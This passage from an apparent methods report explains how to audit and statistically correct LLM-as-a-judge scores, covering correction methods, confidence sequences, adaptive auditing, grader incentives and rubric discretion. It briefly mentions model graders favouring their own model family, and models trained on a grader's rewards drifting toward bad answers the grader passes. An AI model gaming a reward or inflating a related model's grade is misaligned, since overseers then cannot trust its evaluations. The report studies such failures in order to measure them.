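The covariance is the share of answers that both sides passed minus the product of their pass rates, or 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.144. The best weight is therefore 0.144 ÷ (0.2244 × 1.2), or about 0.53, and the margin falls to 5.6 points.

For pass-or-fail grades, an evaluator can get practically the same result without calculating λ. In the audit, 108 of the 132 answers that the grader passed deserved to pass (81.8%), as did 12 of the 68 that it failed (17.6%). The grader passed 792 of all 1,200 answers and failed 408. Applying the audit shares to those counts gives 648 + 72 = 720 answers that deserved to pass, which is again 60%.

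### A correction can make the score less precise

Every method gives 60% in the example because the grader passed 66% of both the audited and the unaudited answers. The methods separate if it passes 700 of the 1,000 unaudited answers instead of 660:

| Method | Score if 660 pass | Score if 700 pass | 95% margin (with 660) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts' grades alone | 60% | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Simple difference | 60% | 64% | ±6.5 points |
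| Tuned difference | 60% | 62% | ±5.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 60% | 67% | ±9.9 points |

The margins apply to the model's quality on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

In this example, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a considerably less precise estimate than the experts' 200 grades alone. It multiplies every change in the raw pass rate by 1/0.60, or about 1.67. It also uses the audited answers only to measure sensitivity and specificity, which leaves out the useful evidence that 120 of the 200 deserved a pass.

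The simple difference can also be worse than the experts' grades alone. If the grader's specificity were 0.50 instead of 0.70, the margin of the simple difference would be 7.3 points. The tuned form avoids this in large samples because it can set λ close to 0.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order holds generally for pass-or-fail grades when the audit is a random sample. The tuned difference is the most precise possible method in large samples, the simple difference comes next, and Rogan-Gladen comes last unless the grader is perfect. In the paper's simulations, the tuned intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of the simple difference. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were only 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

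Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' responses. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the model graders, and a random 10% of the votes served as the audit. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned difference, 35 to 44 for the simple difference and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. An interval 96 points wide gives almost no information about which model people prefer. For three of the six combinations of grader and model pair, the uncorrected score's interval never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the votes.

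This comparison leaves out intervals computed from the audited votes alone. Each audit contained only about 41 to 49 votes, which by the standard formula would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the tuned intervals. The model graders predicted the votes poorly (sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing gives 1), so their grades added little information, and estimating λ from so few votes probably added some error. The tuned method's theoretical advantage therefore doesn't guarantee a gain when the audit is small and the grader is weak.

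### How much expert grading a model grader can save

The tuned difference makes each expert grade go further. In the example, its variance is 0.00081, compared with 0.0012 for the experts' grades alone, so the 200 expert grades are as informative as about 294 without the model grader. Dorner and colleagues show that the greatest possible gain depends on the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the reference grades. With unlimited model grading, the expert grades count as if there were

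1 ÷ (1 − correlation²)

times as many. The correlation in the example is the phi coefficient of 0.62, which gives a factor of 1.63. The model grader could therefore never make 200 expert grades worth more than about 325, however many answers it graded.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that this factor can't exceed 2 when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 900 of the grader's 1,000 verdicts are right. The grader then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. If all its mistakes are false fails, it fails all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones, so only half of the answers it fails are wrong. The squared correlation is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8.

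The limit matters most for new models, which may well be better than any available grader. Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench only when the strongest models of the time graded much weaker ones. The limit applies to pass-or-fail scores and unbiased estimates. It doesn't apply when a reference answer, a test suite or another advantage makes the grader's verdicts more accurate than the graded model's answers.

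Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared the number of expert grades needed with and without a model grader. Eight models answered the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and each model graded the answers of the other seven. For each of the 56 pairs, the study calculated

label efficiency = expert grades needed without the model grader ÷ expert grades needed with it

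for the same precision, assuming unlimited free model grading and the best possible mix of deserving and undeserving answers in the audit. A value above 1 means that the model grader saves expert work.

Only 6 of the 56 pairs had a value above 1, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images. The highest value was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right but the value was 0.25, so an evaluator using those verdicts would have needed four times as many expert grades as one working without them. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a grader that passed every answer would have been right nearly as often.

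Choi and colleagues use the Rogan-Gladen correction, which makes model graders look worse than they are. With it, the grader in the running example has a label efficiency of about 0.65, although the tuned difference makes the same grader worth using. For the other 50 pairs, the study shows that Rogan-Gladen would waste expert grades, but a tuned correction might still have saved some. However, the study's assumptions make the six successful pairs look better than they would in practice, because nobody knows which answers are correct before grading them, and finding the best mix for the audit would take extra expert work.

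Choi and colleagues also calculated the cost per expert grade above which each of these six pairs saves money. The thresholds were about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. Specialists' grades often cost more than a few dollars, so the cost of model grading would rarely be the obstacle for the first four pairs.

An evaluator can get a similar benefit from the graded model's stated confidence. In the same study, every answer came with the model's stated confidence in it. Most models were overconfident, but their confident answers were still correct more often than their doubtful ones, so the researchers grouped the answers by confidence for a stratified audit. With 200 expert grades, sampled in proportion to group size, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated score was 2.46 points. The error with a simple random sample would have been about 2.8 points, and reducing it to 2.46 would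 have taken roughly a quarter more expert grades. Sampling equally from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most of the grades went to small groups.

### Carrying a correction to another model

An evaluator who has paid for one audit may want to use its results for the next model too. Suppose a second model has a true quality of 30%, and the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on its answers. The raw pass rate is then 48%. If the specificity falls to 0.50 on this model's answers, perhaps because its mistakes are more convincing, the raw pass rate rises to 62%. Correcting these scores with the audit of the first model gives:

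| Method | Same specificity (0.70) | Lower specificity (0.50) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No correction | 48% | 62% |
| Subtract the old 6-point difference | 42% | 56% |
| Apply the old shares (81.8% and 17.6%) | 48% | 57% |
| Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates | 30% | 53% |
| True quality | 30% | 30% |

In the first column, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate is right. The 6-point difference fails because it came from a model with a true quality of 60%, and the bias on the second model is 18 points. The old shares fail too, because 81.8% of the grader's passes were deserved on the first model but only 56% on the second, which has far more bad answers.

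Lee and colleagues argue for Rogan-Gladen despite its lower precision because it remained unbiased in a simulation where the other corrections did not. They fixed the true quality of the graded answers at 50% and varied the quality of the audited answers from 25% to 75%.

Lee et al. and Chen et al. recommend different methods because they assume different kinds of audit. If the audited answers are a random sample of the answers being scored, the two sets have the same quality on average, and the evaluator should use the tuned difference. If the audited answers come from elsewhere, their quality may differ from that of the answers being scored. Rogan-Gladen is the only one of the four methods that can give the correct score when it does, provided that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

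Even then, the carried correction is imprecise. With 1,000 answers from the second model, the 95% margin around the 30% is 13.1 points. Experts could achieve the same margin by grading a random sample of 47 of the second model's answers, and the evaluator would not have to assume anything about the grader. Reusing an old audit of 200 answers therefore saves the experts only 47 grades. With 100 expert grades, the margin would be 9 points.

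### When error rates can be carried over

In the last column of the table, Rogan-Gladen is wrong by 23 points. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact bias that remains, with unlimited data, when an evaluator uses error rates from one set of outputs on another:

bias = [true quality × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − true quality) × (old specificity − new specificity)] ÷ old J

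For the second model, this is (0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × 0.20) ÷ 0.60, or about 0.23. The confidence interval runs from 43% to 64% and excludes the true 30%, because its formula assumes that the old error rates still hold. If the specificity fell below about 0.44, the second model's corrected score would exceed the first model's 60%, although its true quality is half as high.

Such reversals also occur on real benchmark data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports a case on MMLU-Pro where using the same error rates for two models reversed the comparison between them. Fiedler warns that these results can appear highly certain, and recommends checking both the grader's quality and how much that quality differs between the models.

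A grader's error rates can differ between models even if it applies the same standard to every model and doesn't know which one wrote an answer. Suppose its specificity is 0.80 on short answers and 0.40 on long ones. If three quarters of the first model's undeserving answers are short, the grader's average specificity on that model is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. If only a quarter of the second model's undeserving answers are short, the average is 0.50.

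Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of expert-graded records of agents working on the web. The sensitivity of the three model graders fell from 0.84–0.88 on the shortest third of the records to 0.18–0.48 on the longest third. Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents produced errors from −19 to +10 points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that length alone may not have caused the drop, since long records probably differ from short ones in other ways, such as task difficulty.

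A grader's scores can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes graders as overconfident in answers from models of their own family. In the earlier example of self-preference, the grader reported 72% for its own model, whose true quality was 60%. The old Rogan-Gladen correction would lower this only to 70%, while subtracting the old difference would lower it to 66%. Rogan-Gladen does worse here because it magnifies the part of the raw score that the old error rates don't explain.

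A grader that is weaker than the models it grades can completely reverse their ranking. Dorner and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers, when the grader uses its own answers as the key and every model correctly answers at least the questions that the grader does. Suppose the grader is right on 80 of 100 questions. A model that is right on 90 differs from the grader on ten questions and scores 90%, while a model that is right on all 100 differs on 20 and scores 80%. The grader marks a model wrong on every question that the model gets right and the grader gets wrong, and no single pair of error rates could correct all the models' scores.

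### Correcting within groups of answers

If the evaluator knows which features of an answer affect the grader, Ameur and colleagues show that error rates can still be carried over within groups that share those features. The method has three requirements:

- Within each group, the grader's errors must not depend on which model produced the answer.
- For every kind of answer the new model gives, the audit must include both deserving and undeserving examples.
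- The grader must do better than guessing in every group.

The evaluator then corrects each group separately and adds up the results. Suppose the second model gave 325 short answers and 675 long ones, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 in both groups:

| Second model's answers | Number | Passed by the grader | Specificity | Deserving answers after correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 325 | 170 | 0.80 | 150 |
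| Long | 675 | 450 | 0.40 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | | 300 |

For the short answers, the calculation is (170/325 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.46, and 46% of 325 is 150. The total of 300 in 1,000 matches the true quality of 30%.

The first audit was too small to support this correction. It contained 80 undeserving answers, of which only 20 were long. A specificity estimated from 20 answers is so uncertain that it alone would put a margin of about 38 points around the final score. Dividing the answers more finely makes the problem worse. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 groups defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 audited records, only about 21% of the new agent's records fell into groups with enough examples of both kinds, and the average error was 19 points. With 4,800 audited records, those groups covered 80% of the new agent's records, but the average error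 was still 8 points. Auditing a random 12% of the new agent's own records kept the error at about 2 points.

Adding more model graders is one way to avoid expert grading altogether. If three graders are better than chance and their errors are unrelated, an evaluator can work out both their error rates and the true quality from the pattern of their agreements. But model graders share errors. When Ameur and colleagues made the simulated graders' errors increasingly dependent, this method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while a random audit of 10% of the records kept the average error below 1 point.

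### What to report for several models

Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit of each agent's own records as the default. Their estimator extends the tuned difference. It predicts the expert's grade from the grader's verdict and features such as length, then uses the audited records to correct the predictions, giving more weight to records that were less likely to be audited. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the auditors draw the records with known probabilities and grade them correctly.

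The researchers compared this method with a single Rogan-Gladen correction applied to all four agents in a simulation. The single correction used exactly known average error rates, so it had no sampling error from the audit. Its largest bias was still 24.5 points, compared with under 0.3 points for the audited estimates. Its 95% intervals contained the true score only 1.6% of the time, compared with about 94–95% for the audited estimates, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. The researchers designed the simulation so that the agents would produce different kinds of records, so these figures show how badly a shared correction can fail rather than its typical performance. They have not yet tested the method on real agents with live model graders.

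If nobody can audit the new model, the evaluator can report a range instead of a single score. Suppose the first audit had contained no long answers. The correction would still give 150 deserving answers among the second model's 325 short ones, but the number among its 675 long answers could be anything from 0 to 675. The true quality is then between 15% and 82.5%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is too wide to be much use, but the old audit can't support a narrower one. The evaluator can narrow it with outside evidence. For example, evidence that at most half of the long answers could deserve a pass would lower the upper limit to about 49%.

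When scores are ranges, Ameur and colleagues suggest that a leaderboard give each model every rank its range allows. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose ranges lie entirely above its own, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number whose ranges lie entirely below. Using the experts' grades alone, the first model's range is about 53% to 67% and the second's is 15% to 82.5%, so either model could be first or second. With the second model's upper limit at 49%, the first model would rank first, although sampling error in the second model's limits could still make the ranges overlap. Expert grades for 100 of the second model's own answers would be a better basis for the ranking, because a result near 30% would have a margin of error of only 9 points.

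## Auditing graders over time

The audit in the running example found an 18% error rate for one version of a model grader on one model's answers. A month later, the evaluator may be using a different version of the grader or the model. Anyone who keeps relying on a grader has to keep auditing it, and repeated audits create a statistical problem that a single audit doesn't have.

### How an audit goes out of date

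When a provider updates a model grader, the experts' grades remain valid because they describe the answers. The evaluator can run the new version on the 200 audited answers without new expert grades. Suppose the new version changes 24 verdicts, correcting eight errors and introducing 16. The number of errors rises from 36 to 44, and the error rate from 18% to 22%. The 95% margin around this 4-point rise is 4.8 points, so the rise could be due to chance. With two separate samples of 200 answers, the margin would be 7.8 points, because the samples could also differ by chance in how hard their answers are to grade.

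This shortcut fails when the graded model changes, because the old answers give no information about the new model's mistakes. The change can also be gradual. For example, training on a grader's rewards can push a model towards bad answers that the grader passes, which lowers the grader's specificity. In either case, experts have to grade some of the new answers.

Human graders drift too, through fatigue or shifting criteria. An evaluator can detect this by having graders regrade some of their earlier outputs without telling them. The expert auditors need the same check, because if they have become stricter since the last audit, the model grader will appear to have become more lenient.

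Small changes are hard to detect when each audit uses a fresh sample. If an auditor compares two audits of 200 answers each, using a standard test at the 5% significance level, the test will detect a rise in the true error rate from 18% to 30% about 80% of the time, but a rise from 18% to 24% only about 30% of the time.

### Checking until the result looks decisive

Suppose the experts audit 20 answers a week. Each week, the evaluator tests all the results so far against the old error rate of 18% and raises the alarm as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the grader hasn't changed, a single test after ten weeks would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing every week raises that to about 19%.

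The error rate in a growing sample fluctuates randomly, so every test adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten tests at the 5% level on ten unrelated samples would raise at least one false alarm with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The probability is lower for the weekly tests because each reuses the earlier weeks' results.

The statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how false alarms accumulate in their 1969 paper *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for equally spaced tests, along with the stricter threshold that keeps the overall risk at 5%:

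| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm at 5% per test | Threshold per test for an overall 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 100 tests the risk is 37%, and with no limit on the number of tests a false alarm is certain to come eventually.

These figures assume roughly normal data, which requires reasonably large batches. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a Statistics in Seattle blog post that reruns part of the 1969 calculation, simulates yes-or-no results with a test after every observation. The chance of a false alarm was only about 6% within ten observations, because so few results can rarely be significant, but it reached 26% within 150.

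Pocock's stricter thresholds can change a conclusion. In a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, 31 of 59 patients responded to one and 23 of 67 to the other. A single test gives a p-value of about 4%, which would normally count as significant. Pocock treated it as the last of five planned tests, for which the threshold is 1.58%, and called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

An evaluator can use the threshold from the table if they decide in advance how many times they will look at the data. This is difficult for someone who watches a dashboard or wants to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

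### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as results come in, that stays valid however often anyone looks. The difference from ordinary intervals lies in what has a 95% probability:

- Ordinary interval: for a sample size chosen in advance, the interval contains the true value.
- Confidence sequence: every interval in the series contains the true value.

*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee no longer holds if someone looks at the data to decide when to stop. A confidence sequence allows this because its guarantee covers every possible stopping point.

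One way to build such a sequence is to bet against each possible error rate. Take the claim that the grader's error rate is still 18%. An imaginary bettor starts with $1, multiplies it by 0.30/0.18 (about 1.67) whenever the experts find an error, and multiplies it by 0.70/0.82 (about 0.85) whenever they find a correct grade. If the claim is true, the average factor is

0.18 × (0.30/0.18) + 0.82 × (0.70/0.82) = 1

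so the bet is fair. A fair bet of this kind has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The evaluator can therefore check the balance after every answer and raise the alarm when it reaches $20, with a false-alarm risk of at most 5%. If the error rate has really risen to 30%, this takes about 75 audited answers on average.

The factors in this bet are suited to detecting a rise to 30%, and the bet would miss a rise to 22% more often than not. Practical methods therefore split the dollar among many bets. Repeating the procedure for every possible error rate gives the confidence sequence, which at any moment contains the rates for which the balance from betting against them is still below $20.

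*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates checking the data 100 times with an ordinary 5% test and with tests based on bets. The ordinary test raised a false alarm in 19.5% of runs by the tenth check and 37.6% by the last. The tests based on bets did so in about 2% of runs.

The protection makes the intervals wider. One of the methods in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) produces intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many observations, so offsetting even a factor below two can require many more observations.

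A confidence sequence for a single error rate also assumes that the rate isn't changing. If a grader has an error rate of 18% for nine months and 30% in the tenth, audits of the same size each month give an overall rate of 19.2%, which hides the large recent increase. After a known update, the evaluator should start a new sequence. To catch unannounced changes, they also need to examine recent results separately.

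### Adaptive audit rates

An auditor grading a stream of outputs can also vary the chance of auditing each one. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with confidence sequences to estimate an average human grade, such as the share of outputs that people would pass. Several model graders score every output, and a random draw then determines whether a person grades it too.

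The chance of an audit is proportional to how uncertain the human grade is, given everything known about the output beforehand:

audit probability = estimated standard deviation of the human grade ÷ a constant

The constant keeps the average audit rate within the budget. For a pass-or-fail grade, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability that a person would pass the output. It is 0.5 when q is 50%, 0.3 when q is 90%, and about 0.1 when q is 99%. If the method audits 40% of the outputs whose q is 50%, it audits 24% of those whose q is 90% and 8% of those whose q is 99%. In the experiments, the audit probability never fell below 5% (or 2.5% when the budget was 5%).

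The method estimates these uncertainties from the human grades it collects. It audits every output at the same rate until it has at least 30 grades, then trains a prediction model on them and updates it regularly.

In the main simulation, three model graders scored 10,000 outputs and the audit rate was 20%. The confidence sequence contained the true average throughout in more than 95% of 500 runs. Separate runs with audit rates of 5%, 10% and 15% also kept the guarantee. To isolate the effect of the audit rate, the researchers calculated an ordinary interval once, at the end of each run:

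| Audit rate | Expected human grades | Average interval width | Narrowest competing method |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 500 | 7.0 points | 7.4 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4.9 points | 5.1 points |
| 15% | 1,500 | 3.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 20% | 2,000 | 3.4 points | 3.6 points |

A simple random sample of 500 human grades, without any model graders, would give an interval about 8.8 points wide. Narrowing it to 7.0 points with human grades alone would take about 57% more of them. At the 20% rate, the final confidence sequence was 5.4 points wide on average, about 1.6 times the width of the ordinary interval.

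Varying the audit rate contributed only a small part of the gain. It took about 10% fewer human grades than auditing every output at the same rate to reach an interval 6 points wide. Auditing outputs on which the model graders disagreed was much worse than using a constant rate. Disagreement is a poor guide to where an audit will improve the average most, because model graders can disagree about an output whose human grade is easy to predict and agree about one on which people are split.

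The researchers also applied the method to 10,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, to estimate how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people. The true rate was about 62%. The method needed about 870 human grades to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest competing method. However, an evaluator who had chosen the sample size in advance could have reached the same width with a simple random sample of about 360. The freedom to stop at any time more than doubled the number of grades needed here, so it is worthwhile only if the evaluator will use it.

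### Why faulty model graders don't invalidate the audit

Gao, Hu and colleagues damaged their simulated graders in three ways. They made all of them too generous, so that a score of 50% became about 82%. They raised the correlation between the graders' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82. Finally, they reversed the graders' response to a hidden quality that affects human grades, on the same 8% or so of outputs. The confidence sequences remained valid in all three cases.

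A simplified version of the calculation shows why. For each output, the method starts with a prediction of the human grade. If a person grades the output, the method adds

(human grade − prediction) ÷ audit probability

Suppose the prediction is 0.8, a person would fail the output (a grade of 0), and the audit probability is 25%. Three times in four there is no audit, and the value is 0.8. Once in four there is an audit, and the value is 0.8 − 0.8/0.25 = −2.4. The average is 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 2.4 = 0, which is the human grade, and it would be the same for any other prediction. A poor prediction only makes the values more scattered, so the auditor needs more human grades to reach the same precision.

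Whether the result is valid therefore depends on the random audits, while the quality of the model graders affects how many human grades are needed. This is a strong practical argument for random audits, since they make it possible to correct for a model grader's faults without knowing what they are. The correction works only if every output has a known, positive chance of being audited. Gao, Hu and colleagues also assume that the human grades contain no errors and that the stream of outputs doesn't change over time, so the method doesn't solve the problem of drift.

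### Spot checks as an incentive

With paid human graders, audits can also prevent errors. Suppose careful grading costs a grader $2 worth of extra effort per output, and the evaluator deducts $50 for every error an audit finds. A careless grader is wrong 40% of the time and a careful one 10%. If p is the share of outputs audited, care pays when

p × $50 × (0.40 − 0.10) > $2

so p has to exceed 2/15, or about 13%. For 1,200 answers, that is about 160 audits. Even careful graders would lose about $0.67 per answer in deductions, which their pay has to cover. A $50 bonus for each audited grade that proves correct would give the same incentive, but would cost the evaluator about $6 per answer.

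The required rate is very sensitive to how much care improves the grades:

| Deduction | Careless error rate | Careful error rate | Audit rate needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $50 | 40% | 10% | 13% |
| $100 | 40% | 10% | 7% |
| $50 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| $50 | 5% | 2% | more than 100% |

The last row could describe a safety test in which 95% of the outputs deserve a pass. A grader who passes everything without reading is wrong only 5% of the time, so even checking every grade wouldn't make careful grading worthwhile for the grader.

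Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse a similar problem in classes where students grade each other's work. A student can put effort into judging an essay's quality, or just look at something easy to observe, such as its length or number of grammatical mistakes. In the basic model, these easily observed features are unrelated to quality and look the same to every student. Teaching assistants can check some essays, and the grades they give are noisy but unbiased.

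One possible incentive is peer prediction, a family of methods that reward students for agreeing with each other. But students can then earn rewards by all grading on length. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no general scheme based only on the students' reports can guarantee that honest, careful grading is the most rewarding outcome for everyone. The same danger exists when several people grade AI outputs and are paid for matching one another.

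The alternative is to give students a fixed reward for grading unchecked essays and, on checked ones, a reward that depends on how their grade compares with the teaching assistant's. With enough checks, careful grading becomes each student's best choice whatever the others do. The paper proves that adding peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, for any of the general peer-prediction methods its authors knew of. If everyone else is grading on length, a reward for agreement gives a student another reason to do the same, and the spot checks have to outweigh it.

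The paper also uses a scoring rule that helps when nearly everything passes. A grader earns a point for matching the trusted grade on a checked output, and loses a point if their grade for one output matches the trusted grade for an unrelated one. If 95% of outputs deserve to pass, a grader who passes everything scores 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 on average. A careful grader who is right 98% of the time and also passes 95% of outputs scores about 0.98 − 0.905 = 0.075. At $50 per point, careful grading becomes worth the effort at an audit rate of about 53%, which is still expensive but now feasible.

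These theoretical results assume that graders care only about their average earnings and treat every output the same way. Real graders may be careful only where they expect a check. This conflicts with adaptive auditing, which might check easy-looking outputs only 5% of the time. If graders can recognise those outputs, an audit that is also meant to motivate graders must check even those outputs at least 13% of the time in this example.

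### Acting on an audit

An evaluator should decide before an audit which results will lead to action, because they may be tempted to explain away an inconvenient error rate afterwards. An evaluator who will tolerate an error rate of up to 20% can keep the grader if the whole interval falls below 20%, stop using it if the whole interval lies above 20%, and otherwise continue the audit. With the original interval of 13% to 24%, they would continue. Because the results determine when the audit ends under this rule, the evaluator needs to use a confidence sequence.

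How to respond to a bad audit result depends on what caused the errors. Regrading works well if the errors are concentrated in one kind of output. Suppose 27 of the 36 errors were in the 40 audited answers that contained tables, and the full set has 240 such answers. If experts regraded all 240 correctly, both passes and fails, the overall error rate would fall from 18% to about 4.5%. If the errors are spread evenly, correcting the overall score statistically takes less work than regrading everything.

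When a grader keeps misapplying a clear rule, the evaluator can retrain a human grader, or rewrite a model grader's prompt or train the model further. The changed grader is in effect a new one and needs a new audit. That audit needs answers that weren't used in the repair, because a prompt rewritten to fix 36 known errors may fix few others.

If the experts disagree among themselves because the rubric is vague, retraining the graders won't help. The evaluator then has to change the rubric and regrade the outputs of every model in the comparison, because scores under the old and new rubrics measure different things.

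A published score should be withdrawn, at least until a correction is ready, if the errors could overturn the claim it supports. Suppose the model with the reported 66% was ranked above a rival with 62%, and an audit found no bias in the rival's score. The first model's corrected score of 60% would put it two points behind. Withdrawing a score doesn't fix a model already trained on the faulty grades. Its developer may have to return to an earlier version, or train it further with corrected grades and audit the results.

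The evaluator also needs to know when the problem began. Running the model grader every day on the same 200 audited answers requires no expert time and can show when its verdicts changed. Without this record, every grade since the last satisfactory audit is in doubt.

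## How consistency is weighed against discretion

An evaluator who rewrites a rubric after a bad audit has to decide how much to leave to the grader's discretion. A stricter rubric usually makes grades more consistent, but when a strict rule doesn't fit an output, graders who follow it will give that output the same wrong grade every time.

### Hart and Dworkin on discretion

Legal philosophers have long debated the same problem for judges. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. Every general rule has unclear cases like this, and Hart thought that the law doesn't determine an answer in them, so the judge has to choose one. Rubrics have unclear cases too. If a rubric requires an answer to cite a source, a link to a relevant paper clearly counts, but a link to a page that has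 since disappeared may or may not.

Ronald Dworkin replied that judges also have principles to guide them when no rule settles a case. A rule either applies to a case or doesn't, whereas a principle can apply and still be outweighed by another. In one of his examples, a New York case of 1889, a man had murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. The will was valid under the statute, but the court refused the claim on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin held that a judge who weighs principles is still looking for the right answer and isn't free to choose whichever answer they like.

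Suppose two graders who understand the rubric equally well give a borderline answer a 3 and a 4. On Hart's view, both grades may be acceptable, which is the indeterminacy described above. On Dworkin's view, at least one grader has weighed the principles wrongly, even if nobody can prove which. On either view, the evaluator needs to know how often the written criteria settle the grade.

### When principles agree, conflict or are silent

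Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, devised a way to measure this for preferences between two responses. They first ask which response each principle favours, if either. There are three possible results:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different responses.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

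For example, the reply "Take an aspirin" may do better on helpfulness, while "See a doctor" does better on referring people to experts. The list of principles doesn't settle which one matters more, so someone has to decide. When there is consensus among the principles that one response is better, no such decision is needed, so the researchers call a preference for the other response arbitrary.

They applied this test to two sets of human preferences that developers use to train models to be safe: part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2,354 pairs of responses) and PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422 pairs). The 21 principles came from an earlier project on public input into AI rules, and included "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The principles conflicted on 15–20% of the pairs. Where they agreed, graders went against them at these rates:

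| Grader | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| People, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| People, asked which response is more helpful | – | 20.0% |
| People, asked which response is safer | – | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o's rates are so low partly because GPT-4o also judged which response each principle favoured. The researchers acknowledge that these rates therefore partly measure how well it agrees with itself. The other rows depend on its judgement too. If GPT-4o picked the wrong side on 10% of the consensus pairs, and its errors were unrelated to people's choices, the correction for auditors' errors would lower the 28.9% to (0.289 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or about 24%.

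"Arbitrary" is also too strong a word for much of what remains. The human graders didn't have this list of principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful. A consensus can also rest on a single principle, since each of the 21 principles favored neither response in more than half of the pairs. If the only principle that favors either response is the one against giving professional advice, a person may have a good reason to prefer the other response. The 20% for helpfulness may largely reflect graders following their instructions, which were to leave safety to a separate question.

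The study has stronger evidence that preference data contain unwritten priorities. When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, people usually favored rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and gave little weight to helpfulness, obedience or free speech. No principle won every time. Two reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and are then used to train other models, reproduced this order fairly well, ranking 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from people. The chat models trained with those reward models differed on 71% and 44% of the pairs, while a random order would differ on about 50%. But the model that differed on 71%, based on Llama-3 8B, also went against agreed principles more often than chance would, so it may have been unable to follow the grading prompt.

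In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that longer lists of principles can't remove the need for interpretation, because somebody still has to decide which principle takes priority in a given case. Razeghi proposes that graders record why they let one principle override another, much as judges give reasons for a ruling. Reviewers can't learn those reasons from a preference alone. Writing reasons takes time, but an evaluator could require them only where principles conflict.

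### Arguments for binding graders

One argument for strict rules is that they make scores comparable. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading open-text legal answers, describes how much graders can differ without them. In one German study, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice exams using a model solution but no point scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average. In another, the spread was 5.25 points in a group without a point scheme and 2.94 in a group with one.

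Reducing the spread in grades doesn't make them correct or make a comparison between models fair. METR's estimate varied more than twentyfold depending on the rule for cheating attempts. Graders who apply a rule consistently can also still misgrade one model's outputs more often than another's.

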